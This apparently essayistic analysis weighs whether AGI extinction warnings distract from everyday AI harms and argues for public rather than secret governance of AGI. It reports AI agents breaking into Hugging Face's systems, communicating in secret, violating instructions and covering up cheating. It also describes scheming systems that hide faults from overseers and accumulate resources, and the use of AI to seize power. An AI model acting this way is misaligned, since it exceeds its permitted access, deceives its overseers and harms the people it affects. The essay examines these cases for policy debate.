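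Some executives, then, plausibly find the subject convenient, but it is harder to show that their talk caused the result. The sequence Kayser-Bril describes would look the same if von der Leyen had worried about extinction and, separately, about European firms falling behind. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies facing regulation usually play down their products' dangers, as tobacco companies did. They think exaggerating them would be risky, because frightened politicians may regulate more. They also doubt that extinction talk caused the recent surge in investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer.

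People who work for AI companies have also called the warnings a distraction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Richards's co-author, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks the warnings are a trick to bring in regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they are a trick to prevent it. Both could be partly right if the companies want rules that burden their smaller competitors more than themselves. Neither theory explains why a researcher who has just left an AI company would give the same warnings, and a warning can be correct even if it helps somebody's business.

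### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim directly in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

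The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times, so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

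The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

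Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will look true by luck, so they adjusted the results. After the adjustment, only three changes in the table are statistically significant: both increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, and the Study 1 increase in its perceived capability to cause immediate harm. If anything, the last increase means that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms too.

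Only the −0.42 in Study 2 favours the distraction claim. People who read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller. After the adjustment, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051), which is too close to ignore. But Study 3, designed partly to check the earlier results, found a small change in the opposite direction. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a slight fall remains possible but a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely.

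Participants in every group in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. People seem able to read something alarming about the distant future and still keep in mind immediate harms such as losing their job to AI.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the rest of the claim. Participants read five headlines in a few minutes, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. The control group had also lived through the extinction headlines of 2023, so the experiments compared people who had seen some of this coverage with people who had just seen more. Participants rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas newspaper editors and legislators have limited space and time and must choose between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term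 risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim, in which warnings distract individuals from everyday harms, but do not show how warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

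### What moves people to act

A person can stay worried about job losses and still spend time writing to a legislator about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) campaign for governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they examined what people say they would act on and concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve that goal.

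A survey in June 2025 polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships between people.

In October 2025 the campaigners also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person did 15 rounds, and in each round saw four messages and had to choose the most and least compelling. The ratings in Zurich did not force people to choose between messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

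Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have been more persuasive. The respondents also only said what would move them, and the campaigners did not count who signed a petition afterwards. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the public is too preoccupied with extinction to care about anything else. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

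This may have changed since. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But Trippenbach and colleagues had already cited polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. They suggest that many people were prepared to believe in the danger well before the autumn of 2026 but didn't do much about it.

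The campaigners propose to use everyday concerns to build political demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Concern about jobs and children would then draw attention to AGI, which reverses the usual complaint that AGI warnings draw attention away from such issues. It is unclear how well this would work, because a law that keeps children away from companion chatbots may not affect how a company trains its next frontier model.

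### How experts rank the dangers

The complaint depends on dividing AI's dangers fairly neatly into everyday and catastrophic ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a single scale. Over three rounds in late 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

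The five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, were almost tied:

- dangerous AI capabilities, 3.49
- competition between developers, 3.49
- weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49
- concentration of power, 3.47
- false information, 3.44

Most lists of everyday harms include false information and unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The study counts the latter under concentration of power. No single danger dominated the experts' worries. When each expert chose three top concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

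They also estimated the chance that each risk would turn catastrophic by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average answer was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Even if everyone made sensible efforts to reduce the risks, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of turning catastrophic, slightly more than the 9% they gave misaligned AI.

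These percentages are easy to misread because an event counted as catastrophic if it caused either losses of over $100 billion or more than a million deaths or equivalent damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is far easier to reach than the others. Forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Under the broader definition, ordinary harms qualify as catastrophes if enough people suffer them, which is partly why ordinary and catastrophic harms overlap so much.

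The study measured what experts think deserves attention rather than what receives it, so it can't show whether public warnings distract from everyday harms. It does weaken the idea of two rival camps, since a government that followed these rankings would have to work on unemployment and misaligned AI at the same time.

### Laws and officials' time

The claim that warnings about existential risk crowd out everyday harms is most plausible for governments, where time is short. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to a *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, notes that existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but compare it to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming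 because countries can deal with much other pollution at home.

Policymakers can take up catastrophic risks without neglecting everyday harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement as well as testing of powerful models. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as dangerous.

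In September 2026, California passed both frontier-AI bills and a ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone. This suggests that attention to catastrophic risks does not reliably displace attention to workers.

Recent changes to the European Union's AI Act are mixed evidence for the critics. In July 2026 the EU delayed the law's duties for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and policing and are among its main protections against everyday harm. But the EU also added bans on AI-made abusive imagery, another everyday harm. Companies subject to the high-risk duties had an obvious reason to want a delay, regardless of legislators' views on the risk of extinction.

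Cases like these can refute only the extreme version of the claim, that a government worried about AGI will do nothing else about AI. Nobody can know what laws California would have passed if its legislators had never heard of AGI. They might have passed a stricter one on firing and funded its enforcement. Counting laws also doesn't measure how strong they are, and a legislature can easily pass a weak bill on discrimination just to appear attentive to the subject.

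Better evidence would come from counting hours of hearings, news articles and grant money on each subject before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 or Coxon's resignation in September 2026. The result could depend on whether the count measures shares or amounts. If coverage of AI doubles and most of the new articles are about extinction, the share about surveillance can fall even if newspapers print more articles about it. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 about amounts. Search interest in AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and organisations working on them continued to receive funding. That is evidence against a collapse in attention, but it is three years old and doesn't rule out that attention would have grown faster without the warnings.

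### Crying wolf

Another worry, shared by some people who believe in the danger, is that warnings could come too early. If experts announce a threat to humanity and nothing happens for fifteen years, voters and politicians may stop listening just as the threat becomes real.

Experts who give such warnings will probably be mocked later even if their estimates are right. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Nation. If the true figure is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will still be alive in 2036 and able to mock him. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but many readers will remember only the date.

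In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He cites predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and of an unsustainable world population in the 1970s. He applies the same reasoning to unemployment, because earlier fears that machines would destroy jobs also proved wrong. Discrediting warnings about extinction may therefore not help displaced workers, since people who dismiss those warnings may also dismiss fears about jobs.

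His list also includes someone who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 arrived within months and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million in three years. It seems harsh to count the warning as a foolish panic, since it was right about the kind of disaster, though wrong about its size.

Correct warnings can also be ignored. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, is by sceptics who consider the extinction warnings sincere but mistaken and counterproductive, yet think that societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and it put the cost of adequate preparation in most countries at one or two dollars per person a year. Even after Covid, governments have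 not carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The sceptics say this is because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

The worry about credibility is a good reason to state odds and dates carefully and to say in advance what would count as evidence against the warning. It is a weaker reason to warn only in private, because officials can also tire of repeated alarms, and if the meetings are closed, nobody outside will know that they have stopped listening.

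### When a rogue agent hacks a company

Harm from misaligned AI was easier to call speculative in 2023 than it is now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face. The agents were misaligned, since they broke constraints their developers had set, but they harmed the company much as any other break-in would have.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shows how sceptics can accommodate this. It was written by people who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and they doubt talk of conscious machines. But they accept that the agents used message boards to communicate in secret, violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. They argue that software can do terrible damage without a mind of its own, and that companies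 and governments have to account for that.

This suggests that some of the dispute is about wording. A critic who wants officials to focus on demonstrated harm now has a case of an AI system ignoring its limits. Rules that made companies test whether their agents stay inside a test environment would protect other firms from being hacked next month, and the tests might also warn of a more serious failure of control. Extinction is still a long extrapolation from such incidents, however, and someone can regard the Hugging Face attack as a serious crime without expecting later attacks to end civilization.

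*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to society now can also make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts would presumably be worse at responding to a pandemic or a runaway AI. The fellows who wrote in The Boston Globe trace both present and future dangers to companies' incentives to build AI that serves them at other people's expense.

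Some everyday harms are separate from the danger of misalignment. The Nation describes Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The article argues that fear of disobedient machines helps people avoid thinking about obedient ones. Better alignment would not prevent these harms, because a system that does exactly what its users want is harmful if they want something terrible. Nor would it stop a landlord from using software to turn away tenants of a certain race. Research on preventing AI from escaping control will do little for those tenants, so it does compete for attention and money with work that would help them.

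### From distraction to secrecy

Even if warnings about AGI do crowd out attention to everyday harms to some extent, specialists could work on AGI while newspapers and ordinary legislators returned to wages and wrongful arrests. This wouldn't require giving AGI to a closed security body. Asteroid defence, for example, is left to specialists and gets little public attention without having to be classified.

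Many of the people who complain that public warnings distract from everyday harms would also be appalled by the proposal for secret committees. Nearly all their lists of neglected harms include surveillance, and security agencies carry out much of it. Richards and colleagues mention military misuse and misuse by authoritarian governments, and they treat tight government control of AI research, on the model of nuclear weapons, as something most researchers would reject. Hanna and Bender object to companies keeping their evidence secret as proprietary information, but independent researchers would be no better able to check that evidence if a government classified it.

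Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends privacy and free expression, raised these fears before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. The chairman opened the hearing by praising a new executive order that called for classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Guariglia (2026) urged caution about using AI for national security at all, because without proper safeguards it could amplify threats to civil liberties. According to EFF (2026), he warned about mass government surveillance and raised the problem of government secrecy. His testimony was about how the state uses AI, and he did not argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. But it shows why someone who cares mostly about everyday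 harms might not want agencies they already distrust to handle the larger danger.

Concern about AGI is more likely to crowd out everyday harms in budgets, research careers and officials' schedules than in people's worries, and secrecy would also be a poor remedy for that. A secret committee would still need money, engineers and senior officials' time. It might need more than an open body would, because its members would have to follow classification rules. Work on everyday harms could keep losing money to AGI, and people who objected would lack the figures to support their case, because legislators couldn't easily compare the committee's spending with spending on enforcing discrimination laws.

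## The case for public debate

Supporters give three main arguments for publicly debating questions such as whether anyone should build AGI and who may declare it safe. First, people exposed to a grave risk should have a say in whether to take it. Second, citizens can't judge officials whose work they can't see, just as legislators can hardly argue that a secret committee should spend less when they can't see what it spends. Third, a small group working in secret is likely either to miss a fatal mistake or, if everything goes well, to end up with far too much power.

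### Consent

The political scientist Robert Dahl developed the argument from consent in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture based on the book, defended it against the best case he could find for the other side. He was writing about missiles, but the reasoning carries over to AGI:

1. Building AGI may expose everyone to grave and irreversible harm.
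2. People exposed to such harm should have a say in whether to run the risk, unless somebody else is clearly better qualified to decide for them.
3. Technical experts are better qualified to estimate the risk, but not to decide whether it is worth taking.
4. Nobody can have a real say about a risk they know nothing about.
5. So experts should advise in public, and citizens, or representatives they can remove, should decide.

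Most of the dispute is about whether experts are also better qualified to decide. Dahl uses the term "guardianship" for the view that they are, meaning rule over a matter by a small group thought to know best, without public control. Plato, Confucius and Lenin all defended versions of it, Lenin in his theory of the vanguard party. Corrupt and brutal regimes have often used it as an excuse, but Dahl didn't think that refuted it, because democratic ideas would also look bad if judged by their abuses.

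The best case for guardians starts with technical skill. Nuclear strategy is difficult, mistakes in it could kill more people than mistakes in almost any other policy, and most citizens have no time to study it. The scientists and officers who manage the weapons know far more, and they may care about the public good as much as anyone. If the present experts fall short, the state can train better ones. The case seems at least as strong for AGI. Hardly any voters could find the flaw in a frontier model's safety case, and nobody could reverse a bad decision after losing control of the system.

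Dahl accepted that governments need this knowledge, but the hardest questions in nuclear policy were moral ones. Is it right to threaten a nuclear war to prevent one? Which targets may a country attack? If Soviet missiles were already in the air, what would the United States achieve by launching its own, apart from revenge? A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but that doesn't make her an authority on whether to kill them. Dahl suspected that specialised work might even dull a person's moral sense.

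Choosing between risks is partly a moral matter, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Dahl illustrated this with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so comparing the averages doesn't show which is better. Most people choose the certain 200, but most choose the gamble when the same options are worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

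Dahl also imagined two nuclear strategies. The first had a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if it failed, nearly every American would die. The second was more likely to fail, but the resulting war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the first has a 5% chance of failing and the second a 20% chance. The expected loss is then about 5% of the population either way (0.05 × 1 = 0.2 × 0.25). But only the first could end the country, and no expert can say how much extra weight that deserves.

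AGI could present a similar choice. Suppose everyone agreed that a project had a 2% chance of ending in loss of control and would otherwise cure several cancers ten years sooner. A healthy 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with one of those cancers might reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead, and a degree in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide whose wishes should count for more. In practice, nobody knows the actual probability either. Dahl thought experts lost their remaining advantage when the probabilities were little more than guesses.

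Dahl did not think the state could solve the problem by training its guardians in ethics as well, because he believed no single discipline contains both the moral and the technical knowledge that policy requires. He suggested that anyone who claimed to have mastered such a discipline should write policies in a dozen fields and let specialists in each field examine them. He also thought experts relied on assumptions about how the world works that other people could often judge as well by using common sense. For example, critics predicted trouble when the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries go back to single-warhead missiles.

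Facts and values are harder to separate than this may suggest, as Dahl admitted. Voters who are sure that the chance of losing control is zero, or that it is 90%, will judge the risk badly even if their values are good. The argument from consent is therefore no reason to ignore experts. It gives experts an added duty to explain the risk to the public, who will then decide without them.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and even questions universal suffrage. It is hard to deny that some people judge better, but somebody has to identify them. Dahl complained that no twentieth-century regime of self-appointed guardians had a satisfactory way to choose and train them, or to remove those who turned out badly.

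### Delegating the decision

Elected governments often delegate difficult decisions to specialists, and it would be strange if AGI were an exception. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that delegation can be democratic as long as citizens can remove their representatives, choose between distinct candidates and get enough information to judge them. Dahl similarly distinguished delegation, which people can revoke, from rule by guardians, which they can end only by revolution.

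A closed AI committee could satisfy these conditions if a legislature created it by an open law, could abolish it, and heard enough about its work to decide whether to do so, but a committee that nobody has heard of could not. Voting for a budget isn't enough either. Van Buuren points out that legislatures approve money for nuclear arsenals but have no say over any particular use of them. One leader decides that, with a few checks by other officials, most of them military. Congress could likewise fund an office for AI security without ever agreeing that the office may approve the release of AGI.

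The usual reason for giving one person so much power is speed. A president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. But by an American estimate from 1985, a Soviet attack on Europe would have left the president two or three days to choose whether to use nuclear weapons first. Some AI decisions might also have to be made within minutes, such as whether to cut the power to a model that is breaking into other people's computers, but deciding whether to start a training run that will last for months is not an emergency.

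According to the Blog of the APA (2026), published by the American Philosophical Association, defenders of emergency secrecy treat political survival and effective government as democratic goods in their own right. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy if the secrecy ends with the emergency. But nuclear emergency powers never lapse, because a war could start on any day. If officials regard the approach of AGI as an emergency, their powers to deal with it might not lapse either.

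Consent also raises a problem that no national debate can solve. A runaway AI would endanger people in every country, and most of them have no vote where the leading companies are. Van Buuren makes the same point about nuclear weapons and concludes that no single state can govern them democratically. Giving everyone a veto would not work either, because one person could then block any risky technology. Having a say must therefore mean something weaker, such as voting for the people who decide and having a chance to argue with them beforehand. A public debate in America would still leave out most of humanity, but it would include more people than an American committee would.

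### Accountability

The argument from accountability applies whether or not AGI is dangerous. Officials should answer to citizens for how they use their power, and citizens can hold them to account only if they know what the officials did and why. A secret committee that withholds this information prevents citizens from judging its work. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that for elections to work as oversight, citizens need at least a right to information, whether or not they use it.

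Secrecy can undermine accountability even during a public debate. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) gives the example of the months before the 2003 Iraq war, when the Bush administration argued publicly that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. The administration relied partly on classified information, so people could dispute its conclusions but not check all the evidence. Both claims turned out to be false. An AI agency could likewise cite classified tests to reassure the public about a model or frighten it about a Chinese one.

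In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity, meaning that announcing the principle would defeat its purpose or provoke opposition from everyone because it is unjust to everyone. Passing this test doesn't prove that a principle is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant was thinking of an ideal, rational public, so a principle can pass without anyone publishing it.

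Jeremy Bentham wanted people to actually watch their rulers. *The principle of publicity, public use of reason and social control* (Splichal, 2002) contrasts the "distrustful surveillance" he defended with Kant's idea of people reasoning in public. Bentham's approach is probably more useful for AI agencies, because an official who expects strangers to read her test results has a practical reason to be careful with them. But its benefits are not self-evident. *Transparency* (2018) compares Bentham's list of good effects with later, more sceptical evidence, and observes that people praise transparency in public affairs far more than they discuss what justifies it.

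Kant's test can also wrongly condemn justified secrecy. If police announce that they will raid the local mafia on Tuesday, the mafia will leave, yet the raid is not unjust. The police could pass the test with a vaguer principle, such as "we sometimes keep the dates of raids secret", but a dishonest official could do the same, because almost any principle passes if it is worded generally enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a repair by David Luban. If announcing a principle would defeat it, that is a sign of injustice only if the people who would defeat it have a good moral reason to do so. The mafia has no such reason to evade a raid. But "we will hide failed safety tests so that Congress doesn't stop the project" is wrong by this standard, because Congress might have an excellent reason to stop it.

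### Secrecy about secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the remaining dilemma in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy". Citizens of a democracy should evaluate its policies, but with some policies, as Chinen quotes him, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". If a government publishes its methods for catching people who steal model weights, the thieves will avoid them, but if it keeps the methods secret, voters can't tell whether they work or who else is being caught.

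Thompson argued that a government may keep a policy secret only if it publicly decides to do so. Citizens don't need to see the prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but they should be able to debate the rule that lets an agency withhold them, including who applies it and when it expires. This still allows a good deal of secrecy. Under freedom-of-information laws, an agency sometimes refuses even to confirm that a document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is defensible if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for refusing and there are procedural checks.

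Officials can still hide abuses under a public rule on secrecy if "national security" is among the permitted grounds and nobody outside the agency checks how they use it. Chinen thinks democratic principles give only rough guidance about when to allow secrecy. He would closely question anyone who asks for it, especially before a war or when civil liberties are at stake, and give their case much less weight if they answer poorly. He also points out that hiding an intelligence source is only as important as the intelligence it provides, which may be modest.

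Law professor David Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets makes Thompson's answer easier to apply. In *Deep Secrecy*, he calls a secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow when the public knows it is being denied particular information. Most secrets are somewhere in between, depending on how many people know of them, who those people are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

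Suppose an agency announces that it tests every frontier model for signs of misalignment but classifies the results. This is a shallow secret, because journalists can ask why the results are classified and a legislator can demand to see them. If nobody outside the agency knows that the tests exist, the secret is deep, and nobody will ask. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is hard to file a freedom-of-information request for a document you don't know exists. Pozen allows that deep secrets may sometimes be necessary for national security, but thinks they conflict with democratic values and the American Constitution. He proposes that the government disclose in general terms what it is keeping secret. Thompson's rule would forbid deep secrets almost by definition, because people can't debate a decision they have never heard of.

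Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet too. Someone who expected news of AGI to cause a catastrophic panic could use his reasoning to justify a committee that denies its own existence. The reasoning is coherent, and such a committee might do good, but citizens couldn't tell it from a committee that was hiding its own incompetence.

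Other critics think publicity itself often makes politics worse. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues that politics would be less pathological with less publicity, according to a review published by the Independent Institute. He wants legislators to vote by secret ballot and hold much of their debate behind closed doors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Citizens would know which bills had passed and by how many votes, but not how their own representative had voted.

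A secret ballot protects a tenant from his landlord. John Stuart Mill, who wanted most voting to be open, thought the case for secrecy was strongest where a few people had growing power over the many. The members of a closed AGI committee would be the few, so this argument would not justify their secrecy. Even Kogelmann's legislature would be much more open than most closed channels, because everyone would know what it had decided.

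### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo's case against secrecy is mostly about consequences, so it might persuade someone who doesn't care whether citizens have a right to know. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a secret project would leave a few dozen people to make the system trustworthy and to work out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which repairs cost too much.

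Kokotajlo's argument then depends on distinguishing ordinary faults, which cause bad behavior that engineers can notice and fix, from faults that make a system try to stop them from noticing. Once people have given wide access and responsibility to a system more capable than themselves, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. He expects at least a few such faults in a hurried project that has automated most of its own research. He points out that Starship kept blowing up even though rocket engineers have well-understood laws of physics and detailed simulations. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn.

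The people in charge would also want to believe that they hadn't taken any huge risks. Kokotajlo imagines them considering a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money, the resulting system would be less powerful, and nobody is sure it would work. A tired committee would probably reject it if the current system seemed to be behaving well, especially if the committee thought a rival was two months behind.

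He concludes that the most likely outcome is a set of broadly superhuman systems that the small group wrongly believes to be aligned. The percentages he gives for different outcomes show that he is worried, but they aren't reliable estimates. He says they are what he would answer if forced to guess, they add up to only 95%, and two of their labels, Type 0 and Type 6, don't appear in his own list of kinds of misalignment.

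Kokotajlo also guesses that openness would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the search for flaws. Suppose any one reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers working independently would all miss it about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and three hundred would all miss it about 5% of the time. Real reviewers aren't independent, though. People with the same training, employer and deadline tend to overlook the same things, so a dozen outsiders who think differently might help more than another hundred insiders.

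More reviewers would also raise more false alarms, and somebody would have to sort through them. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. The argument from error also doesn't require telling everyone. Stix and colleagues similarly fear that a company might unknowingly automate its research with a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, and that the system would gather access and resources undetected. Yet they recommend informing only selected people. If error were the only problem, consulting a few hundred well-chosen outsiders sworn to secrecy might solve most of it.

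### If the project succeeds

The outsiders would do much less to address the other half of Kokotajlo's argument. If the secret project works and its systems are aligned with the people who run it, those people would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo says they could tell their AI to help them take over the US government, and later the world.

Kokotajlo also describes how the leaders might be tempted to keep power for a more ordinary reason, the fear of being put on trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way. They would then ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects events to be chaotic enough to tempt even them. Dahl's subjects could at least revolt against their guardians, but a revolt might not work if the guardians had loyal superhuman machines.

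Kokotajlo thinks the President might not prevent this. The project's leaders would bring him in early by telling him that the technology is dangerous and asking for help to keep it from China. When an employee later came forward with a warning, the President would already be part of the project and would be inclined to see the employee as a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case.

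Judges, legislators and rival politicians can resist a plan to seize power only if they know about it, whether the plan is a government's or a company's. Stix and colleagues warn that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. Publicity alone doesn't stop anyone from seizing power, though, and news of what AGI can do might give more people the idea.

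### Ignorant voters and frightened ones

Many officials doubt that public debate would improve anything. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes the suspicion that political leaders and experts discourage participation because they think citizens are badly informed and would decide badly. Citizens often are badly informed, but they can hardly be well informed about a subject that officials have classified, so it seems unfair to hold it against them.

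Expertise may also help less than it appears to. Dahl cites J. Scott Armstrong's 1980 review of forecasting research, which found that experts in many fields predicted little or no better than laypeople. This is some reason to doubt anyone's prediction of when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't suggest that a random voter could test a frontier model.

Debate can also inflame people. An article in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist warns of a moral panic, in which some AI safety experts turn superintelligence or the companies building it into "folk devils" and legislators rush through laws that are hard to undo. The article mentions a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power behind advanced models, but also warned that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

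The article recommends debating laws in public rather than relying on secrecy. It also recommends that these laws be open to challenge and limited in scope, preferably with an expiry date. It reports complaints that the British and American AI safety institutes don't make clear why they concentrate on certain risks, and notes that neither country's legislature voted to create them. Officials can panic too, and outsiders can't calm them if they do so in a classified meeting.

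Polls show growing worry about AI, but this is weak evidence of whom people want to handle the danger. According to New Humanist, YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% to 17% between 2022 and 2023. In 2024, 39% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI possibly ending the human race. Some of these people may want a national debate, while others may hope the army is already dealing with the problem. New Humanist also reports that four in five Americans supported the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed. This is better evidence of who people think should decide, because the bill would have put companies under a public law instead of leaving safety to them. But someone could support the bill and still want the government to keep its own test results secret.

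A more useful poll would name the alternatives, for example by asking whether Congress, a classified government committee or the company itself should decide if a frontier model is safe to release. The flu experiment suggests that the wording could still change the result.

A citizens' assembly is slower but might reveal more. Ordinary residents hear from experts and argue with each other before making recommendations, so their initial lack of knowledge matters less. Van Buuren lists such assemblies, along with referendums, among the ways citizens can take part directly in decisions. However, the quality of an assembly's recommendations on AGI would depend on the evidence its members saw, and they might not see the classified test results most relevant to the danger.

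### Why officials may need the public

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with people who worry about superintelligence but prefer to talk to politicians about job losses or terrorism. He thinks they come across as confused or dishonest because they argue about things they consider secondary. He recalls dinners where such people brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

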